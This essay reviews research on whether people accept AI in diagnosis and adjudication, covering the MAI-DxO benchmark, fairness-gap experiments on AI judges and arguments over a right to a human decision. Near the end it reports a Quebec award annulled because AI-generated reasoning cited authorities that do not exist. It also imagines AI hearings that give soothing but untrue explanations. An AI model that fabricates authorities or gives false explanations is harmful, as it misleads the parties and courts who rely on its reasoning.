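Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 people and found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The results varied so much that a new study could be expected to find anything from a strong preference for humans (1.20) to a substantial preference for AI (0.78). Zehnle and colleagues think that resistance is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. According to their project page, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, the effects shrink as experiments become more realistic. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) reach the compatible conclusion that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance, based on 327 studies of robots, chatbots and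 algorithms in marketing. These averages are a poor guide to what the patient will want, because someone buying shoes has less at stake than someone waiting for a cancer diagnosis.

### How well AI diagnoses

Whether patients are wrong to expect more from doctors depends on how good the AI is. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

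*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers, revealing only what a clinician would learn from that question or test. If the patient never had the test ordered, the model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it out of five. A score of four or more counts as correct, since treatment would then be largely the same.

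MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The other three look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, object to expensive tests that would reveal little, and check the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, an ordinary language model, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

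That case is good evidence against the belief that AI can't take account of odd circumstances, and so are the overall scores. The system's lead over physicians was 47 percentage points on the strange cases and 33 on the more typical ones. If AI were good only at average patients, its lead should have been smaller on the strange cases. But these scores don't measure how well the system does with patients whose bodies or histories are unlike those in the training data, which is different from having a rare disease.

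Nori and colleagues also could not measure how often the system would find a disease that isn't there, because the 304 hard cases include no one who is healthy or has a harmless condition. False alarms could matter a great deal to the patient with the shadow. Suppose 1,000 people have shadows like hers and 50 of them have tumours. With the miss rates imagined earlier, 10% for doctors and 6% for software, the doctors would find 45 tumours and the software would find 47. But if the doctors raise a false alarm for 4% of the other 950 people and the software for 10%, the doctors would send 38 people for a biopsy they didn't need and the software would send 95. Reasonable patients could disagree about whether finding two more tumours justifies 57 more unnecessary biopsies.

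The doctors also worked under unusual conditions. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists typed their questions into a chat window and spent 11.8 minutes on the average case. They could not consult colleagues or refer a patient to a specialist, as they might in practice. The best of them scored 41%. The 2026 comparison again used individual physicians instead of specialist teams. It was also a simulation, so it did not measure whether patients got better treatment or lived longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the study will test how well the system triages people in emergency waiting rooms.

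None of this shows the patient that her clinic's software reads lung scans well. But if she wants a doctor because she believes doctors are simply better at diagnosis than machines, she should give up that belief. A generalist working alone from written information is now much worse at diagnosis than the best AI.

### What people want when the AI is better

Some people change their minds when they learn that AI performs well. In 2023 Robertson and colleagues reported on 2,472 people who had chosen between a human specialist and an AI clinic. A little over 52% chose the specialist and 47% chose the AI. People were substantially more likely to choose the AI when they learned that it was accurate, or when their primary care doctor nudged them towards it. The nudge may not have bypassed their judgement, because a doctor's recommendation is evidence about which option is better.

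Friis and Riley's survey of US occupations suggests that performance matters well beyond medicine. Public support for automation nearly doubled when respondents imagined superior AI. The survey is based on 23,570 ratings, according to the abstract of *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). But respondents imagined cheaper AI as well as better AI, so the increase may not be due only to beliefs about accuracy. Some respondents may also have still doubted the AI while imagining that it outperformed people.

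Friis and Riley also developed a scale for moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, this is why clergy, childcare workers and therapists stayed off limits. The occupations where AI is capable but people find it repugnant include school psychologists and, more surprisingly, fraud examiners. For cashiers, people accepted automation before the technology was ready. Friis and Riley describe the off-limits group as small, yet 42% of occupations lacked public support for automation even by superior AI. Most of the remaining resistance must therefore have another source, such as concern for people's jobs or doubt that the AI would really be better.

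Bracic and colleagues tested more precisely what patients want from medical AI. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In each imagined visit, a booth photographs the rash and an AI system gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent chose six times between two visits that varied at random in six features. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a visit, averaged over the other features.

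| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
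| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prominent US hospital group | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, which is true across the full range from poor to excellent AI. But few clinics would knowingly buy software that performs worse than a general practitioner. If a clinic's software is already as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician there. So these patients cared a lot about avoiding bad AI, and after that they cared about a clinician's presence at least as much as about further accuracy.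 The University of Michigan's press release, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, overstates this by making the clinician sound like a condition of acceptance. On average, a clinician made a visit more attractive, and so did other features.

It's unclear why people wanted the clinician. Respondents learned how accurate the AI was but not how accurate the AI and the clinician were together, so they may have wanted someone to catch the AI's mistakes. If so, part of the 18.4 points reflects another belief about accuracy. That belief may be false, since Bracic and colleagues warn that clinicians have a limited ability to oversee medical AI. Other respondents may have wanted someone to talk to. Because every visit involved AI, the survey didn't measure how many people would have chosen a doctor alone.

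### When distrust is reasonable

A patient may doubt a published accuracy figure because it comes from people unlike her, not necessarily because she is averse to algorithms. Bracic and colleagues point to evidence that AI diagnoses skin conditions less accurately on some skin tones than on others, so a patient with dark skin has good reason to ask whether the software was trained on skin like hers. But few patients may think to ask. Respondents were no less likely to choose AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people than AI whose training data they knew nothing about. Perhaps they assumed the unknown data was just as skewed, which would be sensible because developers often use such data, or perhaps they didn't see why training data mattered.

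She may also doubt that anyone has checked the software where she lives. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI medical devices, but some medical AI falls outside its authority. FDA approval ensures a baseline level of functioning. A local review can establish whether the software works with a particular hospital's machines and patients, but many hospitals can't afford one. Respondents gave local certification less weight than FDA approval or the Mayo Clinic's name, although it may be the most relevant to an individual patient. Better-informed patients would probably ask for more local evidence and trust a famous name somewhat less.

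Companies that sell medical AI can also choose which comparison to publicise. In 2025 Microsoft's researchers reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians working without reference books. In the 2026 study, where physicians could look things up, it was about 2.3 times as accurate on the hard cases and about 1.7 times as accurate on more typical ones. All of these figures are correct, but someone who had heard only the first would have expected too much of the AI in an ordinary clinic.

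This kind of doubt can be put in numbers. Suppose the patient reads that the software misses 4% of tumours. Without that figure she would have guessed 12%, because she knows nothing about the product. Her new estimate should lie between the two, depending on how much weight (w) the published figure deserves as a guide to her own clinic:

expected miss rate = w × 4% + (1 − w) × 12%.

If the figure comes from a distant hospital with different scanners, w might be 0.2, which makes her estimate 10.4%. The clinic's doctors miss 10%, so she can reasonably prefer them even though the software's published figure is lower. If the clinic then tests the software on its own past scans and gets the same 4%, w might rise to 0.9. Her estimate would fall to 4.8%, and she would no longer have a reason to prefer the doctors on accuracy.

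Reasonable distrust therefore shrinks in response to good evidence, and a patient who finds a new objection to every favourable result is probably defending an earlier conclusion. She should also hold doctors to the same standard. Patients' trust in clinicians is linked to how empathetic they seem and how well they communicate, as Bracic and colleagues note, and less directly to how competent they are. If a clinic publishes the software's miss rate but has never measured that of its radiologists, she can't compare the two.

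People can also trust AI too much. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues found that people without medical training rated even inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. A clinic that tries to reduce algorithm aversion by praising its software could lead patients to trust it too much. It would do better to tell patients how often both the software and its doctors miss conditions or raise false alarms for people like them, and who measured those rates.

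## Being judged: the wish to be heard and respected

The builder may accept that an AI arbitrator would get as many awards right as a human one and still object to it. The work ran late because the customer changed the plans twice, and the builder wants somebody to listen to this before deciding about the unpaid bill.

Many litigants also want to be heard. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a New Jersey programme of the 1980s that sent car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration. The hearings were simple, and either side could reject the award and go to trial. Officials expected the programme to save the courts time by replacing trials, but it mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%, and cases took longer to finish. In surveys, the litigants' most common reason for taking part was to tell their side of the story. Both plaintiffs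 and defendants rated this as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

### Why people want a say

In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker argued that people have such wishes because they want to control the outcome. They distinguished decision control, the power to decide the outcome, from process control, the power to influence which evidence and arguments are presented. Two people who bargain over a bill have both. If they go to court, they hand the decision to a judge but still present their own cases. If an official gathers the evidence himself and then decides, they have neither. Thibaut and Walker described several procedures to American students, leaving out words such as "judge" and "lawyer", and a strong majority thought it fairest for each side to present its case to a neutral decision-maker. On this account, the builder wants to mention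 the changed plans because the arbitrator may then award him more money.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a second account in 1988, arguing that people also treat a procedure as a sign of their standing in the group. An official who listens to a man and treats him politely shows that he counts as a full member of the community, whatever she decides. Tyler and Meares (2014) make the same point about groups, saying that people infer how legal authorities regard them and others like them from how those authorities treat them.

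An experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) helps to separate the two accounts. The researchers set students a goal for a task, letting some give their opinion before the goal was fixed, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards could no longer change the goal, yet they rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did. That is hard to explain if people value voice only for its influence. But the students who spoke beforehand gave the highest ratings, so influence mattered too.

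If the builder wants influence, an AI arbitrator that takes account of his argument gives him what he wants. If he wants recognition, it matters what the use of AI implies about his standing. The AI may have no opinion of him, but the people who run the arbitration service do, and they chose the AI. He could reasonably take offence if they sent small builders to software and large developers to retired judges, but he would have less reason to if everyone got the same software.

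### How fair people think an AI judge is

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether people think an AI judge can give someone a fair hearing. Each participant read one of three stories about a 25-year-old man who loses his case. In the first, he goes to arbitration for a refund on a $2,500 camera because he sees a smudge on the lens. In the second, he asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he has robbed a bank, a teller has died of a heart attack, and he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

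Chen and colleagues randomly varied three details: whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker reached the result. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. At an algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. An "interpretable" decision followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor counted.

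Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The difference in perceived fairness between the same procedure run by a human and by an AI is the fairness gap:

fairness gap = average rating with a human − average rating with an AI.

In the first study, with 1,710 US participants in September 2020, the gap was 0.466 points. In the second, with 5,086 participants in March 2021 and only the bail story, it was 0.578. The human judge averaged about 4.8 and the AI about 4.2, so the AI's rating was still slightly above the middle of the scale. The 0.578 gap is about a third of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen rating of the human judge would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 59% of the time.

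In the second study, a hearing made the procedure seem fairer by 0.287 points and an interpretable decision by 0.295. The first study gave almost the same figures. Participants evidently saw some point in addressing a computer. Chen and colleagues connect this with research showing that people apply social rules to machines. For example, people rate a computer more gently when that computer asks for the rating than when another person does.

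Together the two safeguards add 0.582 points (0.287 + 0.295), almost exactly the size of the gap. The table shows what this implies if the effects add up and are the same for both kinds of judge, with a human judge who offers neither safeguard as the zero point.

| Judge | No hearing, decision hard to follow | Hearing, decision easy to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | +0.582 |
| AI | −0.578 | +0.004 |

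Chen and colleagues found that people rated an AI that offers a hearing and an explanation about the same as a human who offers neither, with no significant difference between the two. They call this "algorithmic offsetting". But a human who offers both still scored 0.578 points higher than an AI that offers both. Offsetting is a good argument for replacing an official who decides benefit claims from paperwork alone, but not for replacing a judge who already holds hearings and explains her decisions.

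The sum also holds only if a hearing is worth as much before an AI as before a human. In the second study, a hearing added 0.355 points for the human and 0.226 for the AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a hearing before a human being worth about 0.3 points more than one before an AI. Around a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, so the study may understate what a hearing is worth to someone who notices it.

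The kind of case mattered more than who decided it. In the first study, a human arbitrator in the camera dispute received an average fairness rating of 3.59, while an algorithm that refused bail received 4.22. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, though participants may also have sympathised more with a customer than with a man caught with drugs. The builder's dislike of his AI arbitrator may therefore be partly a dislike of arbitration. The fairness gap between human and AI decision-makers was 0.35 points in the camera dispute and 0.56 at sentencing. That difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't clearly show that people object more to AI when more is at stake.

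### What lies behind the fairness gap

After rating fairness, participants answered questions about the judge. They estimated how often the judge's decisions were correct. They also rated whether the judge had considered all the relevant facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his arguments. With the answers from the second study, Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the fairness gap worked through each belief. This is called mediation analysis, and in its simplest form it multiplies two numbers:

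part of the gap due to a belief = (how much lower the belief is for an AI) × (how much the fairness rating rises with each point of the belief).

Accuracy accounted for 0.174 points, or 29.3%, of this model's estimate of the total gap, which was 0.594 points. Thoroughness accounted for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0% and voice for only 2.0%. The four beliefs leave roughly 29% of the gap unexplained.

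A hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, so the 2.0% doesn't show that people are indifferent to voice. It more likely means that participants thought John had nearly as much chance to speak before an AI as before a human. Chen and colleagues class thoroughness, like accuracy, as a "hard" factor, and factors such as voice and understanding as "soft". But if the builder fears that nobody will take in his point about the changed plans, he fears that the judge won't be thorough. Part of the 27.3% may therefore reflect the wish to be heard.

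Chen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they randomly assigned judges to participants but could not randomly assign beliefs. Someone who dislikes AI for an unrelated reason may rate it low on both accuracy and fairness, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute the effect to perceived accuracy. Chen and colleagues adjusted for participants' trust in legal authorities, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify the remaining assumption. Participants also rated fairness first, so some may have chosen their later answers to fit that rating.

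Hermstrüwer and Langenbach got a different result in their stories about policing, school admissions and refugees. Their 1,598 US participants thought a human alone and a machine alone would be about equally accurate (4.90 and 4.83 on a seven-point scale), but rated the machine's procedure less fair. Adjusting for perceived accuracy hardly changed the difference. One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues' participants knew John had lost. A reader who learns that an algorithm refused John bail may suspect a mistake, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's readers never learned how any case ended. Beliefs about accuracy may thus explain anywhere from almost none to nearly a third of the fairness gap, depending on what people know about the case.

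### Whether people want procedure only to correct errors

The 2026 hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues is a better test of whether accuracy is all that matters, because it randomly varied the error rate. Its job seekers gave human involvement about as much weight as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Wang and colleagues also asked whether safeguards become more attractive when a system makes more mistakes, as they should if applicants want safeguards only to correct mistakes.

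The right to a human review after a rejection, which the study calls an appeal, shows this most clearly. A perfect appeal process can correct 10 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants when the error rate is 10%, and 30 when it is 30%. So if applicants valued appeals only for correcting errors, and valued each correction equally, they would value an appeal three times as much at the higher rate. On average, an appeal raised the chance that applicants chose a system by 15.6 percentage points, so the expected effect would be about 7.8 points at the low error rate and 23.4 at the high one, a rise of 15.6 points.

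The value of appeals barely changed with the overall error rate. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues had decided to count any change smaller than 0.05 as negligible, and the change for appeals met even a stricter limit of 0.03. So did the change for the opt-out, which raised choice by 0.129 on average. The change for the bias audit met only the 0.05 limit. An audit checks for differences between groups and gives a rejected applicant nothing to use, so there was less reason to expect its value to rise with the overall error rate.

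The effect of human involvement was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. If anything, applicants cared less about having a human involved when the system made the most mistakes, the opposite of what we would expect if they wanted a human to correct errors. But the drop was no longer significant when Wang and colleagues used another standard statistical model, so it may not be real. Applicants slightly preferred a human who saw every application to one who saw only those the AI had passed. That preference didn't grow with the error rate either, even though only a human who sees every application can overturn a wrongful rejection.

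The error-correction account could still be right. Wang and colleagues didn't tell applicants how well appeals worked. Applicants may have assumed that a company with a bad system would also run bad appeals, which would offset the greater need for them. Or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than stated. Every system in the study made some errors, so the results can't show what people would want from a perfect one. The job seekers were also US members of an online research panel making hypothetical choices, and they may behave differently when they apply for real jobs.

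These findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues' mediation analysis, in which accuracy and thoroughness explained over half of the fairness gap, if the preference for humans is partly about performance and partly about something else. Specifying the error rate in a survey doesn't remove every belief about performance. The stated rate applied to qualified applicants in general, and a woman who left work for six years to care for her father may think that a human is less likely to reject *her*. She also can't learn from an error rate how carefully anyone will read her application. Chen and colleagues' figures are also consistent with motives other than performance. The studies measured different things as well, since one had onlookers rate fairness and the other had job seekers choose a system for themselves.

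There is disagreement about what will happen as AI improves. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fairness gap may shrink or disappear where people can see that algorithms are more accurate. In the hiring experiment, however, applicants valued human involvement at least as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% as when it wrongly rejected 30%. Better AI may well persuade more people to accept it, but the hiring result is a reason to doubt that accuracy alone will end the wish for a human.

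### When people would rather face a machine

People know that a human judge can also be prejudiced. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager would decide and one where an AI program would. On average they thought the AI would be more impartial, yet 76.7% preferred the manager. They also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One participant complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

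That participant wanted influence over the outcome, much as Thibaut and Walker would expect, but not every kind of influence deserves respect. If charm has nothing to do with the job, an applicant who gets the job through charm takes it from someone better qualified. The builder's wish to explain the changed plans does deserve respect, because his explanation is relevant to what the customer owes him.

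In a second experiment, 369 people chose between an AI that ignored race, gender, age and class and a human who favoured certain groups. The decisions concerned hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. 63% chose the human when the bias worked in their favour, and 19% did when it worked against them. Claudy and colleagues had asked which procedure people would prefer if they wanted to get the job or the loan, so these answers show how people try to win rather than what they consider fair. Among people who knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI. This result is the most telling because they could not simply choose whichever procedure favoured them.

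A vaguer threat of bias had less effect. In a third experiment, 318 people imagined that they were shop managers applying for a new post. Among those who read that people in their industry respected them, 19.3% chose to have an AI interview them rather than a human manager. Among those who read that their industry looked down on them, 41.4% chose the AI and most still chose the human. Claudy and colleagues write that the preference for humans reverses when people think about human bias, but their results support this only where the bias is explicit.

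Policing may be an exception to the preference for human decisions. In one of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's three stories, a police officer or a computer decided whether to search everybody in a small area of a city for weapons. Participants rated the two decisions as equally fair (4.51 for the officer's and 4.50 for the computer's), although they preferred the human in the other two stories. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that police violence has made people trust officers less. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which Miller and Keiser showed black participants a picture suggesting that their city's police force had too few black officers. These participants preferred traffic cameras to a police officer.

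The second account of voice can explain this. If people learn from officials' conduct how those officials regard their group, then a wish for respect can give someone whose group the police treat badly a reason to prefer a camera, which at least doesn't insult her. The cameras could still be used unfairly, for example if a city put most of them in black neighbourhoods.

### How much of the work the human has to do

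Most institutions can divide decisions between humans and machines, so Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared four ways of doing so. The table gives the average fairness rating for each, on a scale from 1 to 7, across the study's three stories.

| Who does the work | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| The computer assesses each case, and a human always does a full analysis too and decides | 5.20 |
| A human does everything | 4.89 |
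| The computer's assessment usually settles the case, but a human sometimes does a separate analysis and has the final say | 4.84 |
| The computer decides, and no human can override it | 4.64 |

Participants liked a human with a computer better than a human alone, mainly because they expected the combination to be more accurate. The two middle ratings are too close to tell apart. People seem to accept a computer doing most of the work as long as a human can overrule it.

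If an arbitration service let software write nearly all its awards and paid somebody to look at a few of them, participants would apparently find this about as fair as a human arbitrator. But this safeguard may do little. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human reviewers often defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check, and can make decisions less accurate when they do step in. The participants' favourite arrangement saves no labour, because the human still analyses every case.

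These ratings also depend on the setting. For school admissions, participants rated a human admissions board (5.15) clearly above a computer that usually decided under human control (4.86). The participants were online workers, 63% of them men, and they knew nothing about how the software worked. Even the least popular procedure scored above the middle of the scale, so the study doesn't show that people find fully automated decisions intolerable.

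People also accept simpler procedures from human courts for minor cases. MacCoun and Tyler found in 1988 that Americans strongly preferred the traditional jury of twelve to a single judge, and thought it fairer and more thorough, but wanted something quicker for trivial cases such as shoplifting. The builder might also accept software for a bill of $200 and insist on a person for one that could bankrupt him. That would be reasonable even though Chen and colleagues found no clear link between the stakes and the fairness gap. They asked how fair each procedure seemed, and a person can think two procedures equally unfair but mind more when the sum is large.

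### Whether seeming fair is enough

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for a court to care if most people do think AI judges are less fair than human ones. First, people who regard a procedure as fair are more likely to obey the law and accept decisions. Second, what citizens regard as fair may matter for its own sake, even if it doesn't settle the question.

There is good evidence that people are more likely to comply with human decisions when they think the procedure was fair. Frey and colleagues cite a 1993 study of court-ordered arbitration in federal courts in nine US states. MacCoun reports that litigants' decision to accept an award in that study was more than twice as closely associated with their view of the procedure (0.47 on a standardised scale) as with the size of the award (0.20). Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on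 whether the outcome is fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure is fair. An AI court whose procedure seemed unfair might therefore lose public trust even if few people complained about its awards. But none of the experiments on AI judges measured whether people disobey them, so the worry about compliance is extrapolated from research on human decisions.

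Compliance also can't be the only reason to give people a hearing. Suppose the arbitration service lets the builder talk to its AI for an hour, then deletes the recording and decides the case from the documents. He goes home satisfied and accepts the award. The service has still wronged him, because it owed him real consideration and his point about the changed plans had no chance of affecting the result. Chen and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that law respects people by treating them as having a view of their own about how its rules apply to them. That is a requirement on how a court acts, so a court can violate it without anyone noticing.

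Perceived fairness still deserves some weight. When many people find a procedure unfair, they may have noticed a real defect. Feeling brushed aside is also unpleasant, even for someone who wasn't. But how people feel about a procedure doesn't determine whether it is fair. MacCoun warns that because people care so much about voice and dignity, institutions can manipulate and exploit them. Chen and colleagues add that people are angriest about being denied a say when they expect to have one, so a benefits claimant who has never had a hearing may give a bad procedure a good rating.

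Sham hearings are therefore a serious risk, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They imagine long AI hearings that never change the result, and explanations that soothe people but are untrue. Some people would recognize the sham. One study they cite found that when people had little influence, speaking up made them think the procedure was less fair. But the students in the 1990 experiment gave better ratings when they had a chance to speak, even when it came too late to affect the decision. That finding is the best support for the idea that voice is about respect, but it also shows how easily an institution could win approval without giving people any influence.

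Some critics think that any hearing before a machine is a sham. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that adjudication lets people take part in the decision in a particular way, by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. A machine that can't respond to reasons can't offer them that. Chen and colleagues illustrate this doubt with experiments from 2017, in which some language systems' accuracy at reading comprehension fell from over 75% to 7% when researchers inserted ungrammatical distractions. Those systems are a poor guide to the AI of 2026, which can follow a long argument and answer it. If the AI changes the award when the builder gives it a good reason and not otherwise, a critic who says it doesn't really understand him has to explain what else he needs from a hearing. The builder might want someone who can answer for the award, but that is different from wanting to be heard.

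An arbitration service can check whether an AI responds to reasons by having the same system decide the builder's case twice, once with his statement and once without. Chen and colleagues quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan making a similar point about racial bias, that nobody can reliably have a human judge decide the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed. If the service repeats the comparison in 1,000 disputes and the statements never change an award, its hearings only appear to give people a say in the decision.

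It isn't enough for the awards to change, because they might change for the wrong reasons. The service should also vary what the builder says. The award should change if he produces an email in which the customer asks for new plans, but not if he makes the same point more charmingly.

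## Being judged: reasons, responsibility and the right to a human decision

Suppose the builder's AI arbitrator passes these tests. It takes account of the changed plans, and charm doesn't affect its award. The builder might still say that a person ought to decide, even if he found the hearing fair. That is a claim about what courts and arbitration services owe people, so surveys of how fair a procedure feels can't settle it.

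A Canadian court upheld a similar objection in April 2026. Michel Jeanniot, a Montreal arbitrator, had decided a dispute between an association of residential care providers and a health authority. A central question was whether their contract could set a strict deadline for claims. The only legal authorities he cited for his reasoning were an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The Quebec Superior Court concluded that he had probably handed the decision to an AI tool and failed to check the result. It annulled the award, which had favoured the health authority, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

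The court's reasoning was narrower than a ban on AI judges. Sookman (2026), who reproduces much of the judgment in translation, traces it to the principle that whoever decides a case must have heard it. The parties had chosen Jeanniot, so they were entitled to his decision. The court added that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor point. If the builder agreed to a human arbitrator, he can also argue that he is entitled to that person's decision. Someone who agreed to an AI arbitrator, or a defendant in a country whose parliament has authorised AI judges, can't rely on this argument and needs a reason why a person should decide at all.

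The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined the main justifications for such a right and concluded that none of them supports a general one. He was writing about government decisions on matters such as welfare and bail, where software predicts outcomes from past data.

### Reasons that someone can defend

A judge who orders the builder to repay money normally has to explain why. This suggests an argument:

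1. A court may bind the losing side only if someone can give reasons for the decision in that particular case and defend them.
2. An AI system can't do this.
3. So an AI system shouldn't make binding decisions.

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira defends a version of this in a 2026 paper (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*). He argues that a court's authority depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend, and that AI systems can't supply these because their outputs are correlations, however accurate overall.

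The second premise is plausible for software that only gives a defendant a risk score of seven out of ten. It is much less plausible for an AI system that can give a reason specific to the case, such as that the customer's email asked for a new staircase, which excuses three weeks of the delay. It remains doubtful whether the system acted on that reason. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which reveals how a system reached its result, from one that is merely plausible. Human judges can also give merely plausible explanations, for instance when they dislike someone and then look for law to justify ruling against them. Huq thinks that a defendant without legal training may find a court about as baffling as an algorithm. With an AI system, a court can at least rerun the case without the email and see whether the result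 changes.

Huq also attacks the first premise. Police officers stop people in the street without giving reasons, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals without saying why. These examples show that the state doesn't owe reasons for everything it does, but it may still owe them to someone who is about to lose his business or his freedom. Huq adds that machine decisions have reasons behind them, because people chose the system's data and goals in advance. But those are reasons for a general rule. They might explain why builders who finish late usually lose money, but this builder wants to know why he lost.

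Some defenders of human judges don't appeal to reasons at all. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) responds to an article by Zoe McCallum, who favors AI judges because they know all the law and aren't affected by the time of day. Downes argues that people sense subtle differences between cases that they can't name or explain. That may be true, but if a judge relies on a difference she can't name, the losing side has nothing to challenge.

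If reasons are what matter, people might be content with an AI system whose reasoning they can follow. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, asked 150 US participants about three equally accurate kinds of AI. One couldn't explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs accurately, but one reasoned in a way that could feel foreign, while the other reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would.

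In a study by Keswani and colleagues, 86.6% of participants could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the AI that reasoned like a person, which is a low bar. When asked about 16 specific areas, a statistically significant majority chose this AI in five, including bail, military targeting and the allocation of medical resources. Humanlike reasoning mattered even when participants could understand both systems. For self-driving cars and kidney transplants, they ranked a humanlike system they couldn't modify above a foreign one they could.

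The survey didn't include a human option, so it can't show whether good reasons would satisfy someone who wants a human judge. It also described the humanlike AI in flattering terms. A better test would offer a choice between a person who gives no reasons and an AI system that gives good ones. The fairness experiments by Chen and colleagues came close to this test. Explanations improved people's ratings of AI judges, but human judges who explained themselves still scored higher. Intelligible reasons are therefore probably part of what people want from a human judge, but not all of it.

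### Someone to answer for the decision

If the award ruins the builder, he may want to hold somebody responsible. The argument from answerability runs as follows:

1. Someone must be answerable for any decision that takes away a person's money or freedom.
2. An AI system can't be answerable, because it has no career, savings or reputation to lose.
3. So a person must make the decision.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show only that a person must *answer for* the decision. A hospital answers for its blood-testing machines without doing the tests by hand. An arbitration service could likewise answer for its AI's awards by explaining them, correcting mistakes and compensating people for harm. The argument needs a further premise, that people can answer only for decisions they make themselves, but employers routinely answer for their staff.

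Still, there is something wrong with making a person responsible for an award that she could not understand or change. She could take the blame, but she couldn't tell the builder why he lost. Answerability therefore requires a person who can examine the decision and reverse it. Pope Leo XIV's position is close to this. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Oversight is a weaker requirement than a human decision, since an AI system could propose a criminal sentence that a judge was free to reject.

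A human judge doesn't guarantee answerability either. In a South African case, a father wanted to move two of his children from their private school to a public one. An acting judge ruled against him and later ordered that the children stay where they were while he tried to appeal. Both sides acknowledged 11 errors in the second judgment. Some references led to the wrong case, some quotations came from other judgments, and one case, cited in five paragraphs, didn't exist.

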